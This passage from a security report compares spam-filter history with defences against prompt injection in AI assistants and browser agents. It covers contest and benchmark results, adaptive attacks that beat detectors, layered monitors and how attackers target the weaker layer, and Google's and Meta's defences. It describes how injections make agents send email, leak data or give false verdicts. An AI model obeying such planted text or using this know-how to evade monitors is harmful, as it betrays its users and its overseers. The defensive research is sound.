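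*The Game Goes On* (Thomas and Samosseiko, 2006) reports that filters had begun to block known web addresses and phone numbers, and that spammers responded by moving their links to newly registered domains. The spammers changed the addresses but still needed to include a link. For an assistant's answers, this favours rules that check whether an answer contains a phone number and where that number came from, rather than a list of known bad numbers.

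### Poisoning a filter that keeps learning

Attackers can change a filter that learns from new mail by sending messages that end up among its training examples. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reviews an experiment in which researchers added common words to spam. The filter came to associate those words with spam and flagged more ordinary mail. In two tests, its precision fell from 84 to 67 per cent and from 94 to 84 per cent.

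An attacker who controls even a small share of a statistical spam filter's training messages can make it block so much legitimate mail that it becomes unusable. This helps the attacker even if no extra spam gets through at first, because people may switch the filter off. The attacker can also target one expected email and keep it out of the recipient's inbox.

The researchers proposed two remedies. The filter can ignore common words, or it can move a word's probability towards the neutral value of 0.5 if an attacker could easily guess that the recipient uses that word. SpamAssassin limits the damage because its word statistics alone cannot push a message over the threshold.

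If a monitor for an assistant's answers learned from users' reports, an attacker with enough accounts could mislead it by marking planted answers as harmless or reporting ordinary ones as fraud. Lowd and Meek suspected that some of the Hotmail volunteers had mislabelled messages on purpose. Google trains its classifiers on attack variants that its own engineers generate, which gives outsiders less opportunity to interfere.

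### When the messages that pass no longer persuade

Graham did not expect filters to catch everything. The argument in *A Plan for Spam* was that a filter can win by forcing spammers to send messages that don't sell. If s is the share of messages that pass the filter, r the share of those that get a response, v the profit from a response and c the cost of sending one message, the average profit per message is

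s × r × v − c

Graham put the response rate for spam at no more than 15 per million, compared with 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalogue. Schneier (2005), in *Combating Spam*, put the cost of sending a message at less than a hundredth of a cent and gave the example of a response worth $10. At exactly a hundredth of a cent, the spammer needs 10 responses per million messages to break even, so a filter that stops just over a third of the messages makes the business unprofitable. But Schneier adds that a skilled hacker can send spam for much less. At a tenth of the cost, the filter has to stop more than 93 per cent of the messages.

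The filter can also lower the response rate, r, by forcing spammers to write blander messages. Graham expected that future spam would have to shrink to a casual line and a link, because filters would catch anything more exciting. If such a message got a quarter of the usual responses, the filter in the cheaper case would need to stop only about 73 per cent of spam.

Jeremy Bowers, in a reply on Cadenhead's weblog, doubted that the few people who respond to spam would stop because the pitch was calmer. Graham pointed out in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that whether filters stop spam depends on these people, about 15 in a million. If a filter takes too much effort to use, they may not use it, and filtering everyone else's mail does the spammer no harm.

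Despite the hope that spammers would give up, spam made up more than 89 per cent of all email in 2010, according to figures from the security company Symantec that Stone-Gross and colleagues cite. Mail servers accepted only about 30 per cent of what the Cutwail botnet tried to send, but that still came to 87.7 billion messages in less than a month. Filters may have kept people from seeing most of this spam without making it unprofitable to send.

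The economics look worse for the defender when a scam notice appears in an assistant's answer. Spam needs an exciting pitch because it comes from a stranger. A user who trusts the assistant may act on a plain sentence about a renewed subscription, so a filter that removes only the excitement may hardly lower r. The profit from each victim can also be much higher. Suppose a stolen bank login is worth $1,000. An attacker who pays a hundredth of a cent per email would then break even with one victim per ten million emails.

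However, the planted text has to get through more stages. The recipient has to ask for a summary, the assistant has to follow the hidden instruction, and the answer has to pass the filter. If the assistant follows one instruction in 100, the attacker needs 100 times as many emails for each victim. A filter that reliably removes unfamiliar phone numbers leaves even a victim who believes the notice with no number to call. Graham's argument is much stronger for that kind of filter than for one that looks for urgent language. It doesn't help against an attacker who only wants the assistant to recommend a product, because that message can be calm, contain no link and still be worth just as much to the attacker.

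### Retraining, secrecy, limits and personal filters

Retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. When spammers could add up to 100 innocent words, the naive Bayesian filter blocked between 63 and 87 per cent less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99 per cent less. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters with examples of the disguised spam, giving those examples extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

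In that test, however, the spammer kept using the same list of words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek assume, and hope, that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. Retraining also requires correctly labelled examples of the new attack, which users of an assistant are less likely to supply than users of email. Keeping old attacks in the training data should help against the cycle in Dalvi's game, where words became safe to use again as soon as the spammer dropped them.

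A filter rule can stay useful even after spammers are able to read it. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (Mason, 2005) followed a rule that matched a pattern in the hidden markers between the parts of an email. It caught 17 per cent of the spam in the developers' collection and no ordinary mail. The rule appeared in SpamAssassin's public code in May 2004 and in a release that September. It stayed about as effective for the first four months, then declined slowly, but still caught a good portion of spam a year after publication. Mason thought this was because many spammers had pirated software they could not update, and because they cared more about getting past the filters of large providers such as AOL.

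Mason chose this rule to show that some rules can last, so it isn't typical. Cutwail's private copies of SpamAssassin show that at least some large operators later tested their spam against it. Like AOL's filter, the filter on a leading assistant would cover so many users that evading it would be worth a lot of work. Graham judged a filter by how well it would hold up if spammers knew exactly how it worked.

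Limiting the number of test emails makes an attack harder. Lowd and Meek think it is reasonable for an attacker to send 100,000 test emails to get 10 million messages through, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The limit would have to be low, because more than 60 per cent of their simpler attacks found 100 useful words with under 1,000 test emails. Hiding the filter's score would not have stopped these attacks, because they used only its verdict. Random wrong answers would not help much either, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results. Ordinary users would also suffer the extra mistakes.

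Graham's preferred defence was to give each person a different filter, trained on their own mail. One spam message got past his own filter because it happened to contain the names of several programming languages. Filters belonging to people who didn't write about programming would probably have caught the same message, so a spammer could not have learned much from its success. Lowd and Meek trained one filter for all users, so their results don't show how much harder personal filters would be to evade.

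A personal monitor for an assistant's answers would be hard to train, because most users will never have a manipulated answer to label. A provenance rule varies between users without any training. If the rule accepts only the verified contacts of the user's employer, an attacker can learn how it works by testing it from another account, but not which numbers are on the employer's list. Even a stolen list would be of little use to a phone scammer who controlled none of the numbers on it.

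## Language-model guardrails tested against adapting attackers

Lowd and Meek judged spam filters by how many test emails a spammer needed to get past them. Developers often test language-model guardrails differently. They collect known attacks, try each one once and report the share that the guardrail stops.

### The trouble with a fixed list

That share is an average over the list, but, as Willison argued, one success may be all an attacker needs. If a guardrail stops 99 per cent of attacks, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker with k attempts gets through at least once with probability

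1 − 0.99ᵏ

If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so this calculation is only a starting point. An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than it predicts, while one who faces a target with no weakness will fail every time.

Developers can also train a model on attacks once they are public, which raises its score on those attacks but does not necessarily protect it against others. In earlier tests of AI agents, OpenAI's GPT-5 followed at most 0.2 per cent of the planted instructions. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that it followed about 23 per cent of a set that people had written for a public contest. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the figure rose from under 5 per cent to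 32 per cent. The contest set was presumably selected from the stronger attacks, which would widen the gap.

Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Hackett and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, tried to evade six detectors and in some cases succeeded every time.

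### The LLMail-Inject contest

The contest simulated an assistant that could read and send a user's email. Each participant played the attacker and wrote an email to the user. The simulated user then asked for a summary or about a topic, and the attacker won if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address without the user requesting it. On the first two levels, the assistant summarised two or ten recent emails, always including the attacker's. On the third, the assistant's search first had to retrieve the attacker's email. On the fourth, the assistant also had to leak a profit forecast from another email.

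The assistant ran on Microsoft's Phi-3 or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with one of five defences:

- Spotlighting marks the text of the emails and instructs the assistant not to obey anything inside the marks. It tries to prevent an attack, not detect it.
- Prompt Shield, a commercial classifier from Microsoft, scores the text of the emails.
- TaskTracker, a linear probe, compares a language model's activations before and after it reads the emails to see whether its task has changed.
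- A model judge is a prompted language model that looks for injections.
- The last defence combined the other four.

Participants knew how the defences worked, but not all of their settings. They never saw the assistant's answer, but after each attempt they learned whether a detector had flagged the email and whether the assistant had sent the message. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Few real attackers get such good feedback, so the contest was a demanding test of the defences.

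The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and a second phase followed in March and April. In all, 839 people made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct. In the main phase, about 24,400 of some 371,000 submissions made the assistant send the right message to the right address. The detectors flagged 21,400 of these, leaving about 3,000 full successes.

The next table shows the share of teams that eventually beat each defence on the fourth level with GPT-4o-mini. The last column gives the average number of submissions a team made before its first success, across all levels of the main phase.

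| Defence | Teams that got through | Submissions before success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Model judge | 32% | 506 |
| All together | 17% | Not reported |

The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, and the number of submissions varied widely among those that did. For the judge, the standard deviation was nearly twice the mean, so some teams needed thousands of submissions and others very few.

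Abdelnabi and colleagues also ran each detector on every distinct email that had made the assistant call its sending tool. The judge flagged 99.4 per cent of those from the main phase, which would look close to perfect on a fixed list, even though about a third of the teams that tried to beat it on the fourth level succeeded. The detection rate covers all of these emails, including many that teams had written for other defences, but a team needed only one email to get through.

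Evading a detector may weaken an attack, much as Graham expected filters to force spammers to write blander messages. The assistant tried to send a message in response to about 19 per cent of the flagged emails but only 4 per cent of the others. But some participants probably sent harmless emails to see how the detectors reacted. Those emails would pass the detectors without making the assistant send anything, which would also produce a gap between the two rates.

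The strongest defence raised the most false alarms. On 1,000 ordinary emails from Enron, Prompt Shield flagged none, TaskTracker 4 per cent and the judge 5 per cent. A system that raised an alarm whenever any detector did would have flagged 10 per cent.

### Attacks the detectors had not seen

For the second phase, the organisers added a blocklist that rejected successful attacks from the main phase and close paraphrases of them, so participants had to find new attacks. The table compares how many of each phase's attacks the detectors caught, counting only emails that made the assistant call its sending tool.

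| Detector | Main phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Shield, original version | 60% | 43% |
| Prompt Shield, updated version | 68% | 49% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-3 | 76% | 90% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% |
| Model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Both versions of the text classifier lost nearly 20 percentage points, and the update didn't make up for the change in attacks. TaskTracker, which checks for a change in what the model is doing, improved. Attackers may find such a change harder to disguise than the wording of an email. But the organisers had also strengthened the assistant's instructions, and attacks that overcame them may have had to disturb the model more, which would make them easier for TaskTracker to detect.

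In the second phase, nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed so many things at once that Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say which change helped. That phase also drew only a quarter as many submissions as the main phase.

New emails can still contain familiar types of attack. In Fomin's 2026 test, a probe also performed worse on whole datasets left out of its training, but datasets differ in more than the type of attack. Neither study isolates how well a detector performs on a type of attack absent from its training.

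### Real injections in BrowseSafe++

Contest entries may differ from what criminals and pranksters put on real websites. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with pages that a browser agent in public use had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They put each injection, unchanged, into a rewritten version of its page and made a matching copy without the injection. Including some pages from an older collection, they had 38,675 pairs covering 12 kinds of website and 24 types of attack.

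An agent can read a page as HTML code, as simpler Markdown text, as an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use), or as a screenshot. The researchers checked that each injection was present in all four forms. They then trained two small detectors, together called BrowseSafe-Guard, one for the three text forms and one for screenshots. They also prompted general models to act as judges.

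Each table cell lists the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate. The detection rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% | 93% / 6.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% / 14% | 97% / 15% | 96% / 14% | Not tested |
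| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% / 4.0% | 77% / 3.8% | 77% / 4.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 95% / 48% | 72% / 29% | 90% / 39% | 25% / 6.7% |

Among the prompted judges, GPT-6 Astra caught nearly all the attacks but flagged about one in seven clean pages. Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms but missed about a fifth of the attacks. BrowseSafe-Guard did better than both on HTML, and it costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

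Detection depended on the form of the page, even though the injection was always there. GPT-5.4 nano caught 95 per cent of attacks in HTML but only about a quarter in screenshots. The effect of form also varied with the kind of attack. In Markdown, detection fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points for injections that tried to change the assistant's role or the user's preferences, but by only 4 points for those that openly told the assistant to disregard earlier instructions.

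Checking a text in several forms can catch more attacks. GPT-OSS, a small open model from OpenAI, caught 74 per cent of attacks with the best single text form and 88 per cent when an alarm on any of the three forms counted. Counting any alarm would also produce more false alarms.

The collection covers dozens of languages, and in 24 per cent of pairs the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English. But Chen and colleagues do not report detection rates by language or kind of website. Since 89 per cent of the injections contain English, a detector could do badly in most other languages without lowering its average much.

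The scores probably overstate the detectors' performance. An injection from a live website entered the collection only if a classifier or one of 25 text patterns flagged its page and three language models, voting twice each, then gave it at least four of six votes. This filtering would often have excluded attacks that are hard to recognise. BrowseSafe-Guard was also trained on the same 24 types of attack used to test it.

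Real attacks keep changing. The researchers had seen 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by late September 2026. Each injection has a date, so future researchers could train a detector on attacks up to a certain day and measure how well it catches later ones.

### The same detector under adaptive attack

The researchers next let an automated attacker revise the injections. It had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, starting with the original injection. After each failure, language models reviewed what the target agent had done and wrote a new version.

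The original injections succeeded on 0.5 to 4 per cent of tasks, depending on the agent, so a test with those alone would have made all seven agents look fairly safe. When the attacker revised them, it succeeded on 31 per cent of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65 per cent against GPT-5.5 and 79 to 95 per cent against the other five agents.

The researchers repeated the attack on one of those agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead.

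| Attempts allowed | Tasks attacked successfully, no detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| 64 | 93.6% | 84.2% |

BrowseSafe-Guard blocked 94.5 per cent of the original injections, but the attacker learned from its failures and still succeeded on most tasks within eight attempts. Without that learning, eight attempts, each with the original 1.4 per cent chance of success, would have succeeded on at most about 10 per cent of tasks.

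BrowseSafe-Guard also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present, from 98 per cent to 91 per cent.

Answers were harder to protect than actions. The detector lowered the attacker's success rate from 82 to 67 per cent on goals that required changing files, messages or other data, and from 98 to 91 per cent on goals that affected only the answer. The more resistant agents also protected answers less well than actions. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker achieved 41 per cent of the answer goals and 8 per cent of the others. An operator who tested only for unauthorised actions would therefore overestimate the system's security.

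One result supports using a separate monitor. Fifteen models were tested, and in 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had detected that injection when asked only to look for one. A second model that only checks the page can therefore catch attacks that the first one follows.

### What developers report

Leading model developers now publish their own injection tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives attack success rates from August 2026 for three versions of GPT-5.6. Between 2.9 and 3.8 per cent of indirect attacks succeeded. Direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker, succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time on the only version with a published figure. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6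 Sol was 97.13 per cent robust against indirect attacks, which implies that about 2.9 per cent succeeded.

These are rates per attempt. At 2.9 per cent, an attacker making independent attempts would have an even chance of success after about 24. Anthropic often reports success rates after several attempts, which are more informative. The Decoder reported that on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against its successor, Opus 5. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

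Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is an impressive result, but the test was small. If the true success rate were 2 per cent, attacks would still fail in all 129 scenarios about 7 per cent of the time.

Results for Opus 4.6, an older model, show how much repeated attempts can raise an attacker's success rate. In Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without added safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

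If every attempt had been independent, the attackers would have reached 79 per cent success after eight attempts instead of 200. Some scenarios were evidently easy to attack and others very hard, so repeated attempts soon succeeded in the easy ones and then gained little. An average success rate per attempt can therefore overstate how much repetition helps, as it did here, or understate it, as it did for the attacker in BrowseSafe++ that learned from failure.

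Comparisons across companies are less certain. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on an earlier Anthropic system card, covers a benchmark with 14 models. After 100 attempts, attacks had succeeded 4.8 per cent of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and up to 75.6 per cent against Google's Gemini models. The Gemini figures come from a competitor and cover older versions, and the current Gemini 4 Carbon appears to be much harder to attack. According to PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, the company's own benchmark is the only known one in which any attack on Gemini 4 Carbon has succeeded. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding such attacks, but even one success shows that the model isn't immune.

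### Whether a higher cost is worth having

A pessimist can conclude that detectors only delay attackers. At least one team beat each detector in the LLMail-Inject contest, and BrowseSafe-Guard raised the average number of attempts per task from about 10 to 17, which is little trouble for an automated attacker. If each attempt cost 10 cents, finding a working email would cost about $9 against Prompt Shield and $51 against the judge, based on the contest's averages. The attacker would pay this only once, so either sum would be negligible if the same email then worked on a million people.

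That argument assumes unlimited attempts and an operator who never reacts. In BrowseSafe++, the detector was more useful when attempts were limited: it prevented success on about 19 per cent of tasks when the attacker had eight attempts and on about 9 per cent when the attacker had 64. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts also gives the operator many chances to notice. If an operator closed an account after 20 flagged emails, the average successful team might have needed up to 25 accounts to beat the judge but only four or five to beat Prompt Shield. The true numbers would be lower, because not every failed attempt is flagged.

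Making attacks harder therefore helps where the operator can limit attempts and quickly block an attack that works. It helps much less if attackers can open new accounts freely or test against a private copy of the detector, as Cutwail's customers did with SpamAssassin. An attack success rate of 84 per cent after 64 attempts is hardly better than 94 per cent where one success can expose a whole mailbox.

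### Rules and monitors under the same attack

No published test seems to compare a hand-written output rule with a learned monitor under the same adaptive attack. LLMail-Inject did not include a hand-written output rule. BrowseSafe++ used its 25 text patterns to collect pages, but Chen and colleagues did not score the patterns as a detector. They also did not report how many manipulated answers contained a link or phone number, so it is unclear how many an output rule could have caught.

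A rule that checks the assistant's actions would have had an unfair advantage in the LLMail-Inject contest. The simulated user never asked the assistant to send anything, so a rule that held back every outgoing email would have stopped every attack, whatever its wording. In real use, people do ask their assistants to send email, and the rule would have to distinguish the emails they requested from those an attacker prompted.

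In a fair comparison, the rule and the monitor would flag the same share of ordinary answers, and the same attackers would get the same number of attempts against each. The attacks would include some that require a link or number and some that only change what the user believes.

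## Using rules and learned monitors together

An operator can use both a red-flag rule and a learned monitor to check the same answer, but then has to decide what happens when only one of them flags it.

### Four ways to combine two detectors

The illustrative rule from the section on false alarms catches 80 per cent of manipulated answers and flags 1.2 per cent of ordinary ones. The monitor catches 90 per cent and flags 0.1 per cent. For now, we assume that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

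If an alarm from either detector is enough to flag an answer, a manipulated answer gets through only when both detectors miss it. That happens 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of the time, so the pair catches 98 per cent. An ordinary answer avoids being flagged only if neither detector raises an alarm, which happens 0.988 × 0.999 = 98.7 per cent of the time, so the false-positive rate is about 1.3 per cent.

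If both detectors have to fire, the pair catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of manipulated answers and flags 0.012 × 0.001 = 0.0012 per cent of ordinary ones. The table applies these rates to a million answers, 100 of them manipulated.

| Scheme | Manipulated answers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule alone | 80 | 12,000 | 1 in 150 |
| Monitor alone | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
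| Either fires | 98 | 13,000 | 1 in 130 |
| Both fire | 72 | 12 | 6 in 7 |

The "either" scheme catches eight more manipulated answers than the monitor alone, but it raises about 12,000 more false alarms, or 1,500 for each extra catch. With a more precise rule that flagged only 0.1 per cent of ordinary answers, "either" would raise about 2,000 false alarms in all.

A third scheme saves computing time by running the rule on every answer and the monitor only on those that the rule flags. An alarm still requires both detectors to flag the answer, so the error rates are the same as for "both", but the monitor checks about 12,100 answers instead of a million. At AgentWatcher's 8.2 seconds per check, that cuts the processor time from 95 days to about 28 hours.

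The monitor never receives the 20 manipulated answers that the rule misses, so the rule should err towards flagging too many answers. A rule that caught 99 per cent of manipulated answers and flagged 20 per cent of ordinary ones would send about 200,000 answers to the monitor. Together, the rule and monitor would catch 89 manipulated answers and raise about 200 false alarms. The email security company Sublime Security uses its rules as a first check. Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* that an alarm from one of these rules usually leads to a further check by a model or an analyst, not directly to action.

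The fourth scheme gives the rule's result to the monitor as one more piece of evidence. Even if the rule and the monitor each give only a yes-or-no result, the four possible combinations call for very different responses.

| Rule | Monitor | Manipulated answers | Ordinary answers | Chance of manipulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fires | Fires | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Silent | Fires | 18 | 988 | 1.8% |
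| Fires | Silent | 8 | 11,987 | 0.07% |
| Silent | Silent | 2 | 986,913 | 0.0002% |

An operator could block the 84 answers in the top row, put a warning on the 1,006 in the next row and let the rest through. A trained monitor can also learn, for example, that a phone number matters less when the user asked for one. SpamAssassin similarly adds the result of its statistical filter to the weights of its rules.

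A rule has to add information the monitor doesn't already have. In the test by Winokur and colleagues, cues such as urgency helped little when the classifier already made good use of the text. A provenance check should add more than an urgency check, because a monitor that reads only the answer can detect urgent words but can't detect that a phone number came from hidden text.

### When both detectors make the same mistake

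The arithmetic so far assumes that errors are independent. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two detectors miss the same action when checking what an AI agent is about to do. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, a set of 174 hand-written patterns missed 13.4 per cent and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, 1.4 per cent of the actions would have got past both, and 1.3 per cent did. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5 per cent, the expected figure was 1.1 per cent, but 5.2 per cent of the actions got past both.

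A rule and a model therefore complemented each other much better than two models did. Some of the overlap between the judges arose because certain actions were hard for any judge. Yang could not determine how much, and the estimates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for errors that are not independent. If two detectors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have correlation ρ, then

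P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

For the illustrative rule and monitor, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. If an action that a detector referred to a human counts as a miss, the median correlation in Yang's study was 0.014 between the rules and a judge, and 0.43 between two judges. "Either" catches about 98 per cent of manipulated answers at the lower correlation and 93 per cent at the higher one.

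The low correlation may not hold elsewhere. The developers tuned the rules on one of Yang's three collections and patched them after seeing failures in another. On the third, which covered work the rules were not written for, they missed 52.9 per cent, and their errors overlapped noticeably with the judges'. All of Yang's tests also used fixed examples, with no attacker looking for actions that both detectors would miss.

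Correlated false alarms weaken the "both" scheme even more. The same formula applies, with false-positive rates in place of miss rates. A correlation of only 0.1 would raise the number of false alarms per million answers from 12 to about 360, and only about one alarm in six would then be correct. Some correlation is likely, because a genuine notice about a blocked card has the features that a red-flag rule checks for and resembles the scams used to train a monitor.

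Testing safeguards separately may not predict how they behave together. Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards against jailbreaks and found that the system refused 83 per cent of harmless requests, compared with the 60 per cent implied by the safeguards' individual results. When safeguards run in sequence, an early one can change the text that a later one receives.

An accurate new detector can also add nothing to existing monitors. Yang extended the rules with patterns for cloud computing, which cut their miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. Every group of three judges had already caught the additional actions these patterns detected, so the extra rules made those combinations no safer.

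### What the attacker has to beat

Under "both", an answer gets through if either detector passes it, so the attacker can concentrate on the easier one. An attacker who learns to avoid the rule every time reduces the pair's detection rate from 72 per cent to zero, however good the monitor is. Using a low-compute rule to select answers for the monitor has the same weakness. Under "either", the monitor still checks the answers that avoid the rule, so the same attacker reduces the detection rate only from 98 to 90 per cent.

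If attempts are independent, an attacker who tries attacks at random would need three or four attempts on average to get past "both" at the illustrative rates, and 50 to get past "either". In the LLMail-Inject contest, combining all the defences roughly halved the share of teams that got through, compared with the strongest single detector.

When the monitor takes the rule's result as a feature, how easy it is to evade depends on how it weighs the evidence. A monitor that has learned never to flag an answer without a phone number is as easy to evade as the "both" scheme.

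### Google's layers for Gemini

Google described its layered defence for Gemini in June 2025, a month before 0DIN published the attack on email summaries. Several of the layers can each stop an attack alone, so the design mostly follows the "either" scheme.

| Layer | What it does | Rule or learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content classifiers | Look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and exclude what they find | Learned |
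| Reminders | Surround the material with instructions to keep to the user's task | Fixed text, but its effect depends on the model |
| Image ban | Stops external images from loading | Rule |
| Link redaction | Removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service considers unsafe | Reputation check |
| User confirmation | Asks the user before a risky action, such as deleting calendar events | Rule, followed by a human decision |
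| Notices | Tell the user that Google has stopped an attack | Neither |

Google also trains Gemini itself to ignore planted instructions.

In an April 2026 update, Gavish also describes fixed policies on how Gemini may use tools in sequence, and emergency pattern matches for new attacks. Google tests each improvement by simulating attacks on applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and off. These tests could show how much each layer helps, but neither the 2025 description nor the update gives any results. In June 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* that text planted in phone notifications could still manipulate Gemini.

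Google has published figures for the Gemini model tested outside the full product. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who asks Gemini to summarise a calendar event. The event contains text meant to make Gemini write the user's passport number into the event's description, where the attacker can read it. An automated attacker adapted the text to each defence.

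| Defence | Attacks that succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0, no defence | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 with a warning after the planted text | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, trained to resist | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 with the warning | 6.2% |

Most of the improvement here came from the warning, and adding the training helped a little more. But the warning prohibited Gemini from revealing any private information, which Shi and colleagues admit would be awkward in a real product, where users sometimes want to share it. They also suspect that the warning works better in this simple test than it would against more complicated attacks.

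The trained model, Gemini 2.5, had looked much safer against old attacks. Planted text that the researchers had developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92 per cent of the time on that model and 18 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5.

One learned monitor did better than the warning. It read the user's request and Gemini's response but not the calendar event, so the attacker could not address it directly. At most 3 per cent of adapted attacks got past it on Gemini 2.0. This approach works when the attack produces a response that makes no sense for the request, such as a passport number when the user asked for a summary. A phone number at the end of a summary about a parcel would be much harder to notice.

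Meta's *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) combines a classifier for incoming text, a language model that checks whether an agent has strayed from its goal, and fixed rules for detecting insecure code. Developers can add their own checks as text patterns or prompts. On simulated agent tasks, the system reduced the attack success rate from 17.6 per cent to 1.7 per cent, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*. The rules probably contributed little to that reduction, since the tasks were mostly office work and not programming.

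### InjectDefuser

InjectDefuser combines instructions, outside evidence and a fixed rule to protect a language model that judges whether a website is a phishing site. A scammer can hide text on the site telling the model that the page is, say, a university's security training exercise. If the model believes it, the manipulated output is a verdict that the site is safe. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, describe three parts:

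1. Prompt hardening encloses the page in markers that the scammer can't predict and tells the model to treat everything inside as evidence, never as instructions. It also splits the web address into its parts, so that the real domain is easier to see.
2. Retrieval works out which brand the page claims to represent, looks up that brand's genuine domains in a list and adds them to the prompt.
3. Output validation checks that the verdict has the required fields and types of value. It repairs small errors and treats large ones as possible manipulation.

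Retrieval gives the model a lookup result and leaves the decision to it, much like the fourth scheme above. Output validation is a rule, but it checks only the form of the verdict, so a false "safe" in the correct format would pass.

The next table compares a minimal prompt with InjectDefuser. The researchers made 2,000 imitation login pages with planted text, and added planted text to each of 25 real phishing sites in nine ways. They counted an attack as successful if the model failed to return a verdict of phishing, including when it refused or gave an unusable answer. The false-positive rates come from 250 little-known legitimate websites.

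| Model | Attack success, imitation pages | Attack success, real phishing sites | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 39.9% → 0.3% | 52.0% → 8.9% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% → 26.1% | 70.2% → 25.8% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% → 36.7% | 67.1% → 20.4% | 6.5% → 25.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% → 61.7% | 77.8% → 48.0% | 2.0% → 3.6% |

The same defence nearly solved the problem for GPT-5 on the imitation pages, but Llama 4 was still wrong on more than half of them. Gemma became safer partly because it flagged more sites overall, including a quarter of the legitimate ones.

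Some of GPT-5's improvement probably came from better instructions, because a detailed prompt without InjectDefuser cut attack success to 10.1 per cent. The same prompt made Grok easier to attack. The results are for all three parts together, so we can't tell how much retrieval or validation contributed. Koide and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. The list of genuine domains must also be updated constantly.

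### Keeping the rules up to date

Rules go out of date, as the spam studies showed, so someone has to write new ones. Bertiger and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it. They removed one human-written rule at a time from the knowledge base of ADÉ, Sublime Security's automated rule writer, and gave ADÉ a malicious email that the missing rule would have caught. They then ran the old rule and ADÉ's replacement on about 45,000 emails that users had submitted over 14 days.

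Across the 11 pairs of rules with published results, the human-written rules made 3,345 correct detections and raised 66 false alarms, while ADÉ's rules made 740 correct detections and raised 16 false alarms. ADÉ's rules were narrower. They were not more precise overall, since about 2 per cent of the alarms were false in both sets. All 16 of ADÉ's false alarms came from one rule, about emails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The comparison favours the human experts because they had a large collection of attacks to work from, while ADÉ had one email.

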